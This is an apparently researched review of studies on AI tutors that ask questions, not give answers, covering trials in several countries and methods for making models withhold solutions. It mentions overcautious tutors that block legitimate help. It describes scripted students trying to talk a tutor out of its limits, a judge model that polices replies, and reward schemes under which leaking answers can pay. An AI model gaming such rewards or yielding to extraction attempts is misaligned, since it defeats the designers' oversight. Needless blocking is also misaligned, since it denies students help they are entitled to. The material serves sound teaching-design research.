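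### Three questions in every four messages

Students and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages. Using another Gemini model, the researchers classified 76.4% of the tutor's messages as scaffolding questions and 2.1% as direct solutions. Most of the rest seem to have been greetings or clarifications. Conversations in which students mainly wanted the solution accounted for 25% of messages in the first week and 6% in the last.

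The figures can't establish Ghahramani's claim that this kind of interaction "ensures that the cognitive heavy lifting remains with the student". A message that ends with a question may first explain most of the method, and the teachers' complaints about long replies suggest that some did. Students may also have got the answer from their partner or from the teacher, who in many classes was going from table to table. The change in what students asked for is also hard to interpret, because teachers wrote the opening prompts and may have become better at writing them.

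Because students shared devices, the researchers couldn't match conversations to individual test scores, so they don't know whether students who answered more questions learned more. Even that comparison wouldn't have shown that answering questions caused the learning, because stronger students are better at answering them.

The Gemini lessons differed from the ordinary lessons in many ways besides the questions. Students worked in pairs, used tablets or computers that many had never had access to, and got immediate replies. Their teachers planned the lessons around written objectives and ended them with a discussion. Teachers also reported great enthusiasm, and one said, "I've seen children rushing to attend classes." If the tablets improved attendance or attention, students might have learned more with almost any software.

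The researchers could have compared asking with telling by giving some classes the same devices and the same four-step lesson, but with Gemini in its ordinary mode. Another group could have worked in pairs on printed questions, to test whether AI was necessary. *Teaching with Gemini* describes the programme as a combination of lesson structure, teachers, pair work and AI, and doesn't claim to isolate the effect of the technology. It calls the teachers' contribution as essential as Gemini's.

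Two teachers described being overwhelmed by students calling for help from all sides. Gemini gave pairs different examples, so students sometimes objected during the class discussion that their tablet had shown something else. In one lesson on whole numbers, Gemini brought up angles, and the teacher had to tell students to retype the original topic.

### British tutors who cut the questions short

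A teacher with a whole class can't read every reply from an AI tutor. In the UK trial by Google and Eedi, described earlier, human tutors read every reply from LearnLM, whose teaching abilities Google has since built into Gemini. Pupils did somewhat better on the next topic after these supervised sessions than after sessions with human tutors alone (66.2% against 60.7%).

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's draft messages with at most a one- or two-character change, such as deleting an emoji. This figure measures how often experienced teachers were satisfied with a message, and it matches the share of scaffolding questions in Sierra Leone only by coincidence. A later check found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts.

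The prompt helped the model a great deal with the mathematics by including the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception that usually leads to it. The tutors mostly had to correct the model's judgement of when to stop. Changes of pace made up 44% of their edits and affected about one draft in nine, while another 20% changed the tone.

This trial comes closer than the one in Sierra Leone to comparing more questioning with less, because both groups of pupils could chat with a tutor. One tutor said that LearnLM asked pupils what had made them choose an answer, whereas she had previously tried to identify the misconception herself. But human tutors ask questions too, and supervised sessions had the advantage of ideas from both the model and the tutor. The difference could also have been due to chance. Google and Eedi put the probability that supervised LearnLM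 was better at 93.6%, and on questions about the original topic, pupils did almost equally well with either kind of tutoring.

The platform chose between LearnLM and an unaided human tutor separately for each session, so the same pupil could have both during the trial. This makes the comparison fairer, since the two groups were largely the same pupils. It also means the trial can't measure the effect of learning from LearnLM for months. Several tutors said they had picked up new ways of asking questions from the model. If they used these in their own sessions, the measured difference would be smaller than the real one.

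Neither trial tested questions from an unsupervised AI tutor. In the UK, a human tutor could stop the questions as soon as a pupil had had enough, and in Sierra Leone, a teacher could come over and explain.

### OpenAI's study mode

College students revising for an exam usually have no teacher at hand. In 2025 OpenAI introduced study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides users through a problem in smaller steps and checks their understanding. Users can turn it off at any time. OpenAI then tested it with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives early results from an analysis still under way in March.

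One group studied with online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI-generated summaries turned off. The others had one of two versions of study mode for sessions of about 40 minutes. In microeconomics, students who were offered study mode scored roughly 15% higher than those without AI. If the group without AI had averaged 60 points, for example, the study mode group would have averaged about 69. In neuroscience, the study mode group did slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

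OpenAI says that technical problems reduced the time some students spent with study mode before the neuroscience exam, which might explain the weaker result. Study mode may also suit some subjects better than others, or the gain in microeconomics may have been partly luck. Two exams are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Students with study mode had AI and the others did not, so this trial also can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of AI help in general. To know whether study mode is better for learning than ordinary ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to compare the two. That comparison is particularly important here because the Middlebury experiment suggested that ordinary ChatGPT can also beat web searches.

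### A national experiment in Estonia

A much larger study of an assistant that asks questions is under way in Estonia, where the AI Leap programme covers all 154 upper secondary schools and about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11. OpenAI and the University of Tartu built the programme's ChatGPT-based app. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial of the app with Stanford University and OpenAI, so the supplier is again involved in the evaluation, this time with two universities.

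When a student requests an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time, according to *AI Leap*, a case study on Apolitical, a website for public servants. A student could answer these clarifying questions without thinking about Greek gods. Other examples require more of the student. The Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* reports that when someone asks about the chemical properties of metals, the app asks what they already know and whether they can think of a case in which a metal reacts. The developers check its behaviour against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it prompts students to catch their own mistakes.

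Students got access in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 had activated an account and just under half of those used the app each week, fewer than one in five of all students in the programme. About 900 students had tested it the previous autumn, and Apolitical reports that they liked being asked questions. Later ratings were less favourable. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (Junghwan Park, 2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on education, gives an average satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 people, more of whom were critics than enthusiasts.

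None of these figures measures learning. The trial's results were due later in 2026 and were not yet in the OpenAI report that Park summarised in November. In that report, OpenAI warns governments not to treat activated accounts, usage or satisfaction as evidence of learning, and recommends independent evaluations that a supplier cannot veto. A risk assessment that AI Leap commissioned from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics similarly recommends judging the app by whether it supports deep learning and the other goals of Estonian education, according to the summary on AI Leap's website.

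One reason for the programme was a fear that AI would widen the gap between students, because those with good study skills would use it to get ahead while others let it think for them. The results from Sierra Leone suggest that a tutor that asks questions may not prevent this, even with a teacher in the room. Teachers may still influence how students use AI. In a ThinkYoung survey of 5,000 European teenagers, also cited by Park, 36% said they had AI do their assignments when teachers gave no guidance, compared with 18% when teachers did. These are students' own reports, and schools that give guidance may differ in other ways.

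Estonia could compare an AI that asks questions with one that gives answers, which the trials by Google and OpenAI don't do. Between 64% and 90% of its students were using tools like ChatGPT for schoolwork before the programme began, so students without the app would mostly have had an AI that gives answers. In Sierra Leone, the classes without Gemini had only their usual lessons. But Estonian students with the app can also use ordinary ChatGPT, and may well do so when they tire of the questions, which would weaken the comparison.

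## Robotics students in Lausanne, and their habits after the tutor was removed

Most of the trials described so far ended with a test that students took without AI. These tests show what students can do alone, but most students, like the Estonians who can switch to ordinary ChatGPT, will go on to study or work with an assistant that mostly gives answers. How they use it may matter as much as what they can do without it. In July 2026, researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, reported one of the few studies of how students use an ordinary chatbot after their tutor is removed. Students who had worked with a Socratic tutor later used the chatbot more to understand their work than those who had worked with a different tutor. The result is encouraging, but only 52 students were left by that stage.

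### Two tutors, then an ordinary chatbot

For six weeks, 66 volunteers from a graduate course in mobile robotics used one of two AI tutors in their lab sessions. Both tutors were meant to make students think before they got help. The Socratic tutor responded with questions about robotics that made students explain their reasoning and think about how the concepts were connected. The other tutor focused instead on the students' requests, and suggested clearer or more specific wording when a request was vague.

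The class then spent three weeks on a group project, with a course chatbot that had no tutoring instructions. The researchers sorted the messages of the 52 students who used it and compared them with each group's marks for understanding in an oral exam.

In the first lab session, the Socratic group did about 0.8 SD worse on the programming tasks, but it had caught up by the third. Tests before and after each session showed no difference in learning between the groups in the first two sessions, but in the third the Socratic group gained 0.72 SD more. The researchers think students need time to get used to being questioned. If so, single-lesson experiments, like most of those in earlier sections, will underestimate Socratic tutors.

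### A gain from a lower start

The 0.72 SD looks less impressive next to the scores it came from. These can be worked out from the researchers' statistical model:

| Group | Before session 3 | After session 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic tutor | −0.27 SD | +0.14 SD | +0.41 SD |
| Prompt-improving tutor | +0.25 SD | −0.06 SD | −0.31 SD |

The scores seem to be relative to the class average on each test, so the second group fell relative to its classmates but didn't necessarily forget anything. The Socratic group finished only 0.20 SD ahead. The other 0.52 SD of the 0.72 SD comes from its having started behind.

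A group that scores unusually low on one test will usually score higher on the next, because some of the low score was bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, show that comparing gains makes a treatment look better than it is when the treated group happens to start lower. They recommend predicting each person's later score from the earlier one and checking whether the treated group did better than predicted.

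The Socratic group scored 0.52 SD lower on the first test, and comparing gains assumes that without any help it would have been just as far behind on the second. But the fit of the researchers' model implies a correlation of only about 0.2 between students' two scores, so the expected gap on the second test was about 0.1 SD. The Socratic group instead scored 0.2 SD higher, which gives it a rough adjusted advantage of 0.3 SD. With 65 students, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

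The Socratic tutor may have contributed to its group's low start in the third session, since students had already used their tutors for two sessions. If so, some of the group's gain was just catching up.

### What students typed during the project

The project results don't depend on those test scores. The researchers used a cluster analysis, which groups students whose messages are similar, and found three patterns:

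| Main pattern in the project | Had the Socratic tutor | Had the prompt-improving tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to understand, with well-written requests | 13 (45%) | 4 (17%) |
| Getting code written, with well-written requests | 14 (48%) | 11 (48%) |
| Fixing errors, with poorly written requests | 2 (7%) | 8 (35%) |

About half of each group mainly wanted code. Among the others, most students who had used the Socratic tutor tried to understand, while most who had used the other tutor tried to fix errors. The difference is statistically significant (p = .017), but would not have been if the analysis had classified two of the 13 students as trying to fix errors instead.

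The two groups had written similar messages while they had their tutors. The researchers conclude that Socratic questioning changes how students approach problems over time, and that the change shows once they are free to ask for anything. That is plausible, since the tutor had given them six weeks of examples of useful questions about their own work. The difference in the project could also be due to chance.

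Students' messages depend on their circumstances as well as their habits. A student whose program keeps crashing will send a lot of messages about errors, and may word them carelessly. Some of the eight students in the bottom row may have had buggier code, or their teammates may have assigned them the debugging.

Project groups with more students who tried to understand got higher marks in the oral exam than groups with more students who fixed errors. Groups with more students who asked for code fell in between and did not differ significantly from the error-fixers. But marks were given to whole groups, so nobody knows whether the students who asked thoughtful questions were the ones who could explain the robot. Strong students may also ask better questions and raise their group's mark, without the questions and the mark affecting each other. The researchers' case for the Socratic tutor depends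 on the tutor changing students' messages and on those messages improving marks, but the evidence for the second effect is only a correlation.

### The missing students and the missing comparison

Fourteen of the 66 volunteers are missing from the project results. Some volunteers did not use the course chatbot for the project and may have used another one, whose messages the researchers couldn't see. Even students who used the course chatbot could have asked it to explain an algorithm and had a different tool write the code.

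Some students turn to another chatbot when an assistant annoys them. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) gave 132 students on an introductory programming course one of four assistants for three short tasks. Two assistants only asked questions, and two gave brief, direct explanations but never a full solution. One of each kind had access to the problem and the student's code. Across all groups, 15% of students admitted to also using another chatbot. The share was highest, at 23%, among students whose assistant asked questions and had access to their code, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups, but this difference could be due to chance. One student complained of "circle reasoning", in which the assistant answered questions with more questions. The true share is probably higher than 15%, because the researchers excluded students who never used their assigned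 assistant.

In their study, students whose assistant asked questions and could see their code rated it lowest for helping them finish the tasks (3.5 out of 5, against 4.1 to 4.3 for the others). Afterwards, they were no better than the others at explaining a bug they had fixed. Their explanations were the least likely to show full understanding, though the difference was not statistically significant. The study covered only one assignment, so it can't rule out the slow improvement that the Lausanne researchers describe.

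The Lausanne study also had no group that used an ordinary chatbot from the start. The Socratic tutor may have taught students to look for explanations, or the other tutor may have taught them to focus on wording and neglect the robotics. In the third session, students copied and pasted 17 of the 35 rewordings that tutor suggested, which takes little thought.

An earlier experiment on the same course gives some idea of what an ordinary chatbot would have done. In *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2025), 26 students filled in a form before each request to ChatGPT for two sessions, while 32 used it without one. The form asked whether the student wanted to understand, implement or debug something, then asked for details. In the third session, everyone used ordinary ChatGPT.

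In the second session, students with the form made more clear requests for help with code. In the third, without it, they wrote much the same messages as everyone else. They learned no more than the others in either session. When Brender and colleagues asked what they would like to use in future, 60% of the students who had used the form wanted only ChatGPT and 12% wanted only the form. Many saw no added value in the form or were used to working another way.

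If the prompt-improving tutor of 2026 had as little lasting effect as the form, its students probably ended up using the chatbot much as they would have anyway, and the Socratic tutor did improve on that. But this inference compares two different tools, used in different years and for very different lengths of time. A third group with an ordinary chatbot would have settled the question.

In a smaller study at Delft, some students described a habit that did last. *AI literacy over tool design* reports that a coaching assistant limited 16 master's students to 25 hints per session. Some said that when they later used unrestricted AI at home, they caught themselves asking whether a question was worth a hint. Nobody checked what they typed at home. Other students found the limit so frustrating that they looked at the screens of classmates who had unrestricted AI.

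The students who did best in Delft, with or without the coach, had made their own rules, such as writing a solution first and using AI only to check it. Students who make rules for themselves may simply be more careful or more interested in the subject, so it is unclear whether teaching the rules to others would help.

### A Socratic tutor for research questions

The Lausanne students who used the Socratic tutor rated it about half a standard deviation less helpful for learning than the other group rated theirs. Trainee biology teachers in Kassel, Germany, were much more positive about their Socratic tutor, but their work was no better.

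*Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (Degen, 2025) set out the plan before the study began. Students read a short text, for example about bats, and write a research question about it. They then improve the question with either a Socratic tutor or a chatbot that has no teaching instructions, and finally write another question about a new topic. One suggested question is whether ultrasound generators, installed for six months, reduce the number of bats killed by wind turbines. It specifies the animals, the intervention, the outcome and the period. If a student left out the period, the Socratic tutor might ask how long the generators would need to run, while the other chatbot could just rewrite the question.

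Degen predicted that students with the Socratic tutor would feel they had reflected more but would produce worse questions than students with the ordinary chatbot, because the chatbot would do much of the writing. He also predicted that the Socratic tutor group would do better on the new topic.

The study took place in summer 2025 with 65 students, 36 of them in the Socratic group. In *Beyond Automation*, the first report on the study, Degen and Asanov (2025) wrote that students with the Socratic tutor felt significantly more supported in thinking critically and independently. They presented this as a challenge to the idea that AI erodes people's skills, but it is weak evidence because the students were judging their own thinking, and a student whose skills were eroding might well give the same answers.

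The later results include the quality of the work. According to Degen (2026), in *AI-mediated instructional guidance*, questions improved somewhat in both groups, with no statistically detectable difference between them. The marking should if anything have favoured the Socratic group, since the raters used the same checklist for a good research question that Degen had built into the tutor's instructions. (On the new topic, his summary says that the results "likewise showed statistically clear overall advantage". The "likewise" suggests that a "no" is missing, but the sentence is too unclear to count as evidence either way.)

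The Socratic tutor may have helped students even though their questions were no better than those of the group with the ordinary chatbot. If the ordinary chatbot wrote half of a good question and the Socratic tutor's students wrote all of theirs, the second group did more of the work and may have learned more. Researchers could check this in the chat transcripts, which record whether the student or the chatbot first mentioned a time period or a comparison. Without such an analysis, the only evidence that students thought for themselves is their own impression.

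The study was also small. Degen calls it a feasibility study in the notes to the published data, *Using Socratic AI to Support Research Question Development Among Pre-Service Biology Teachers* (Degen, 2026). The 65 students could have provided 195 sets of answers over three rounds, but the data contain only 123. The study could have missed a modest difference in quality in either direction.

### Feeling independent and being independent

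A questionnaire can measure independence badly even when everyone answers honestly. The Kassel students said whether the AI had motivated them to think independently. Someone who has just spent a session answering "Why?" has good reason to agree, because the tutor was designed to do that. But they have had no chance to find out whether they can now write a good research question without it.

The error in students' sense of how much they have learned varies in size and direction, so researchers cannot simply correct for it. Socratic tutoring raised confidence more than scores in the fence experiment by Asher and colleagues, and the Delft coach raised confidence but not performance. In Lausanne, the group that may have learned more liked its tutor less. Research on teaching without AI is just as inconsistent. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports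 that medical students felt they learned more from active classes than from lectures, whereas undergraduates in an earlier study felt they learned less from active classes.

One reason may be that students judge their effort by how it ends. A student who has struggled with questions for an hour may conclude that they have learned a lot if they succeeded, or that they are bad at robotics if they didn't. Asher and colleagues' tutor made sure that everyone finished with a correct equation, while the Lausanne students did badly in their first session.

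Research on how people use AI advice has the same problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on AI-assisted decisions, concludes that people's trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether they rely on AI appropriately. Someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them.

Measuring independence directly takes at least two tests, because a person can pass one and fail the other. In the first, people work without the assistant, as in the Turkish exam. In the second, they have an unrestricted assistant, and researchers record what they ask it to do, as in the Lausanne project. A good programmer might do well on the first test but hand all routine code to a chatbot in the second, perhaps sensibly. A weaker one might fail the first but benefit a lot from the assistant in the second by asking for explanations and checking them. Whether students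 feel independent still matters, since those who believe they can manage alone may attempt harder work or stop practising too soon.

Junior software developers face this outside the classroom. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most said AI gave them autonomy because they could finish tasks in programming languages they had not mastered. Several recognised that some of this autonomy depended on the tool, and one felt less autonomous than before. They tended to acknowledge that dependence on AI was a general problem but deny that they were dependent themselves.

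## How models are made to withhold answers

Khanmigo, GPT Tutor and Gemini's Guided Learning mode all run on general-purpose language models, which usually give answers when people ask for them. Developers change this mainly by writing instructions into the prompt, adding separate software that checks each reply, or training the model itself to teach. All three methods can reduce answer leakage (a tutor revealing a solution its designers wanted it to withhold), but each has its own problems.

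### What models do by default

*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,637 replies that GPT-4o-mini gave to 203 students on an introductory AI course at an American university. The students were working on programming assignments, and the model's only instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." Complete solutions made up 55.2% of the replies, and another 40.3% explained an approach that the student still had to apply. Only 2.0% asked students to reason or try something themselves, and 0.3% gave a hint.

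The true share of solutions may be higher. Lee and colleagues used a language model to sort the replies, and in a sample they checked by hand, it had mislabeled 57 solutions as explanations and only 9 explanations as solutions. Students who asked about a concept or wanted to check their work also mostly got explanations or solutions, so students' demands for code don't fully explain the pattern.

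GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, but newer ones have the same tendency. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues asked GPT 5.5 to take over real tutoring sessions and use everything it knew about great tutoring. When experienced teachers thought the student was ready for a harder challenge, the model provided one without helping too much only 4.6% of the time.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) traces this behaviour to two stages of training. Models first learn from huge amounts of text, in which answers usually follow questions directly. Developers then train them on preferences. People, or another model standing in for them, compare replies to the same message, and developers adjust the model being trained to produce more of the preferred kind.

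Suppose a student asks for help with 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, and someone compares two replies, a worked solution and a question about the bracket. That person will probably find the solution more helpful. The question is better only if the student then notices a mistake and can solve the next equation alone, but the person judges the replies before either can happen.

Preferences can also favour teaching if the people comparing replies judge how well a tutor teaches. In Google's *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), educators and other experts compared pairs of AI tutors. One expert in second-language teaching complained that a tutor "simply gave the answers", without any engagement or critical thinking.

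### A Socratic prompt in Boston

The easiest way to change a model's behaviour is to give it instructions in a prompt. The prompt for GPT Tutor in Turkey included teachers' notes on every problem. Gold and Geng (2024) tried a much simpler prompt in *On the Helpfulness of a Zero-Shot Socratic Tutor*. They offered a GPT-4 tutor to 127 students on an introductory data science course at Boston University. The main prompt described GPT-4 as a helpful teaching assistant whose primary goal was to help students learn, and included the homework with its solutions.

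Gold and Geng also attached an instruction to every message a student sent. They told GPT-4 to reply with "a single question that you haven't asked before", which should lead the student in the right direction without answering the homework question, and to stop once the problem was solved. They added the ban on repeats and the rule about stopping because in early tests the tutor sometimes asked the same question over and over and did not stop when it should have.

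The tutor did not strictly follow these instructions, which may have made it more useful. When one student asked what "X" meant in a homework question, it explained that X was the number of hours left until noon or midnight, then asked how many hours were left at 10 am. Students found the tutor most helpful for clarifications like this and for questions about Python's syntax and keywords, where a question alone would have been of little use. They rated it somewhat lower for debugging and for deciding how to approach a problem, where Socratic questioning should help most.

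In a survey halfway through the course, 34 users rated the tutor 4.0 out of 5 on average for helping them learn, compared with 3.6 for ChatGPT and 4.2 for the human teaching assistants. The tutor's lead over ChatGPT could be due to chance. Only 9% of users called the tutor unhelpful, but the surveys had no question about frustration, and most of the class did not answer this survey. An independent coder who read a sample of the conversations judged 6% of them unhelpful before the first midterm exam and 13% afterwards, when the homework was harder. Only 20% of the conversations included a conceptual question. Gold and Geng suspect that students took conceptual questions to ChatGPT because it explained things without asking questions back.

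The tutor gave away the main idea of the problem in 19% of the 347 sampled conversations and the complete answer in another 12%, so in nearly a third of them students no longer had to find the main idea themselves. Gold and Geng consider this acceptable because the average leak was less than "minor" on their scale, but the average obscures how often the tutor gave away the main idea or more.

Much of the rest was not very Socratic either. Students asked for help with debugging in 37% of conversations and asked the tutor to check their work in 43%. The tutor usually pointed out where a bug was or confirmed correct answers. Gold and Geng worry that this deprives students of practice. In office hours, they have found that students who ask "is this right?" often have no confidence in their answer and need to solve the problem again.

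Students who reported using the tutor heavily averaged 67% on the midterms, compared with 75% for light users. Heavy users still did worse after an adjustment for programming experience. But the same method implies that reading the textbook lowered scores by 8.3%, so the students who looked for help were probably already struggling.

### A supervisor outside the model

A student can try to talk a model out of its instructions. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, describes a tutor for two data structures courses at the University of Washington Bothell in which the model does not decide how much to reveal. Pisan divides help into eight levels, or rungs:

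| Rung | The most the tutor may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Acknowledge and encourage |
| 1 | Restate or clarify the problem |
| 2 | Point to a concept, slide or definition |
| 3 | Ask a leading question about the next step |
| 4 | Describe the approach in words, with no code |
| 5 | Work through an example on a different problem |
| 6 | Give an outline of the code with the key lines blank |
| 7 | Show the full solution |

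For each reply, ordinary code sets the highest rung allowed on this ladder. It uses trusted records, such as which topics the student has mastered and whether an exam is under way, and never receives the text of the student's message. The code allows higher rungs for students who have mastered less, and limits stronger students to lower ones so that they have to struggle more. Only an instructor can unlock the top rung, and only outside exams.

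For example, a strong student might paste in a C++ loop that runs one time too many because it uses `<=` instead of `<`, and add, "My TA said you can just fix it for me."

1. A small language model labels the message as a demand for a solution, notes that it contains code and identifies the topic. It can choose only from fixed lists of labels.
2. The system searches the course materials for relevant passages.
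3. The code that sets the ceiling looks up the student's record. A strong student might normally be limited to rung 2, but anyone who shares code can get help up to rung 4. The remark about the TA makes no difference.
4. Another small model suggests a teaching move, such as asking the student to predict something.
5. The main model drafts a reply, with the ceiling in its instructions. Suppose the draft tells the student to use "less than".
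6. A program scans the draft for C++ code, which it would remove. It finds none, because the draft gives the correction in words.
7. A separate model, the judge, compares the draft with the ceiling without seeing the student's message. It objects that the draft names the bug, and the main model writes a new reply.
8. The student reads, "What is the value of i the last time your loop runs, and does the array have an element there?"

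The student's message can affect the ceiling through the labels. Anyone can reach rung 4 by pasting in some code, but no message can unlock the solution.

Pisan tuned the system with scripted students, some honest and others trying to extract answers. In the first run, the judge required revisions to 43% of replies to honest requests for help, and about 23% of all replies exceeded the ceiling. Each round of fixes exposed a subtler problem. When told to base every claim about the course on retrieved material, the model invented citations if the search found nothing relevant. After it stopped writing forbidden code, it began naming the bug in plain English.

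In the final run, the judge flagged none of the honest students' replies, and every reply stayed within its ceiling. But each run had only about two dozen turns, and Pisan had tuned the system on the same scripts. Even a tutor that broke the rules on 10% of turns would have about an 8% chance of getting through 24 turns without a mistake. No real students took part. Pisan also acknowledges that the code scanner misses solutions that are split into pieces, described in prose or written in another programming language, so the system relies on the judge to catch them.

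The supervisor can also be too strict. Pisan counts needless blocking as a failure because students who are refused too often may give up and go back to an ordinary chatbot.

### Training on examples of teaching

Developers can also change the model itself by training it on examples of good teaching. According to *MathTutorBench* (2025), Google trained LearnLM, the model in the UK trial, on a mixture of AI-generated and teacher-written examples, giving more weight to the teachers'. Google's *LearnLM* (2024) focuses on what it calls pedagogical instruction following. A teacher or developer describes in the prompt the teaching they want, and the training makes the model better at following that description. The same model can then give hints in one course and full explanations in another.

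Another model, SocraticLM, learned from 35,000 mathematics dialogues. *How Real Is AI Tutoring?* (2025) describes how three AI models produced each dialogue. A "teacher" asked guiding questions, a "student" with particular gaps in its knowledge answered them, and a "dean" monitored the quality of the conversation.

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) tested SocraticLM with a simulated student. It gave away the solution in 40.4% of dialogues, compared with 29.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model of similar size. SocraticLM was also slightly worse at mathematics than the model its developers started from. Finished dialogues contain another tutor's replies, but not how students would respond to the replies of the model being trained. That may be one reason why training on examples alone did not reliably stop SocraticLM from giving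 away solutions.

### Rewarding the tutor when its student succeeds

Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own conversations. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a small language model as the student and had their tutor hold eight separate dialogues with it about each problem. They scored every dialogue and adjusted the tutor to make replies from the better-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, was:

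reward = *s* + (*p* − 1) × λ

- *s* is the share of correct answers when the student attempts the same problem several times after the dialogue.
- *p* is 1 if all the judges accept the dialogue and 0 if any of them rejects it. The judges are language models that check for leaked answers and unhelpful tutoring.
- λ (lambda) is the penalty for a rejected dialogue, which the researchers choose.

Suppose λ is 0.75 and the student makes eight attempts after each dialogue. In one dialogue, the tutor reveals that x = 17. The student then gets all eight attempts right, so *s* is 1, but the judges reject the dialogue. The reward is 1 + (0 − 1) × 0.75 = 0.25. In another dialogue, the tutor only asks questions, the judges accept it, and the student gets five of the eight right. The reward is 0.625 + (1 − 1) × 0.75 = 0.625. Because this reward is higher, the tutor learns to ask questions instead of revealing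 the answer.

Without the penalty, leaking the answer would earn 1 and asking questions would earn 0.625. Even with the penalty, leaking can earn more on a difficult problem. If the student gets only one attempt in eight right after a dialogue of questions, asking earns 0.125 and leaking earns 0.25. A penalty of 1.5 would cut the reward for leaking to −0.5, but might make the tutor too reluctant to help.

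Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found this trade-off when they compared tutors on 500 new problems:

| Tutor | Gain in student's success rate | Dialogues with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| SocraticLM | 15.9 points | 40.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 points | 0.9% |
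| GPT-4o, prompted to tutor | 33.1 points | 35.2% |

The researchers suggest that LearnLM's small gain shows it is too reluctant to give direct help. But the student retried the same problem with the whole conversation still available, so it could copy any answer the tutor had revealed. A tutor that almost never reveals answers is bound to look worse on this measure.

Macina and colleagues changed the test to prevent copying. If the dialogue is about 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, the student might then have to solve 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4. The student can reread its own messages but not the tutor's. The tutor's reward depends on how much of the possible improvement the student achieves, so a rise in the student's success rate from 40% to 55% counts as 0.25, or 15 of a possible 60 percentage points. If the tutor says something false or hands over the solution, it gets a fixed penalty instead.

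The researchers also trained a version without those two rules, to see whether the new test was enough on its own. This tutor gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, compared with 31% for the version with the rules, although the two tutors' simulated students improved almost equally. Training no longer rewarded leaking the solution, but it didn't penalize it either, so the behavior remained. The researchers ran this comparison only once, on their smallest model. Their largest model leaked in 9% of dialogues, the same as before its training.

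After training, the largest model asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often, although the reward did not measure this. But it stopped giving students work to do independently. Scaffolding is supposed to be temporary, but each training dialogue covered a single problem, so withdrawing support never had time to benefit the student, and the model learned to keep it in place.

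Rewards can discourage endless questioning more directly. *PEARL* (2026) trains a tutor on eight qualities, including Socratic guidance, control of answer leaks and emotional support, and penalizes it based on the number of turns. Such a penalty could also make a tutor rush students who need more time.

### Wrong diagnoses and unrealistic students

A tutor can withhold the answer and still ask useless questions. If it wrongly thinks that a student who wrote 3x − 4 has trouble with minus signs, it will ask about minus signs, and the student may answer every question correctly without finding the mistake. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' training did not make their tutors better at locating students' mistakes. On a test of this skill, scored from 0 to 1, the trained tutors got 0.35 or 0.36, while the original model got 0.39. This may be because the reward came only at the end of a dialogue and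 did not identify the reply in which the tutor had misunderstood the student.

Diagnosis is also difficult for much larger models. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) cites evidence that leading models are poor at estimating what a student knows and at judging which of two questions is harder. In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that leading models did well on tasks with checkable solutions but struggled to apply teaching principles.

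Training with simulated students can make this worse if the students make the wrong kinds of mistakes. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models predict what students would write next in real conversations from Eedi, the mathematics platform in the UK trial. When the real student made a mistake, models that were only prompted to act like a student made the same mistake about 1% to 3% of the time. Models trained on real students' messages did so 5% to 8% of the time. No one could predict every mistake, but a model given a summary of the student's behaviour in that same conversation reached 19%.

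The prompted students also gave correct answers too often and wrote too much. One version averaged 10.9 words per message, compared with 4.1 for real students. When a tutor asked whether a pupil was happy to enter an answer, the real pupil wrote "yes", while a simulated one wrote, "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." A tutor trained with such students gets little practice with the one-word replies that Khanmigo's users often sent.

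Dinucu-Jianu and Macina avoided role-play by using a small model as the student, which makes mistakes of its own. But its mistakes may differ from a 13-year-old's, and it can't get bored or annoyed. Its gains also turned out to be a poor measure of teaching quality. In Macina and colleagues' test, competent tutors produced gains of 0.19 to 0.29, while two tutors that leaked solutions in 83% and 93% of dialogues still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14. Much of the improvement seems to have come from the student's own attempts.

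Better simulations of students may help. *StudentSim* (2026) reports that a chess tutor improved more when its reward came from a model trained to behave like real students than when it came from GPT-5.4 playing the student. A study with people confirmed the advantage, though the researchers call it a proof of concept.

### Testing a tutor's judgement

Researchers usually test AI tutors by scoring the tutors' responses. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,490 examples to test skills such as identifying what a student needs and adapting to it. *TeachLM* (2025) compares models with human tutors on measures such as how much the student talks. Students did nearly 30% of the talking with human tutors, who asked an average of 1.5 questions in each turn that included a question. The leading models did worse on both measures.

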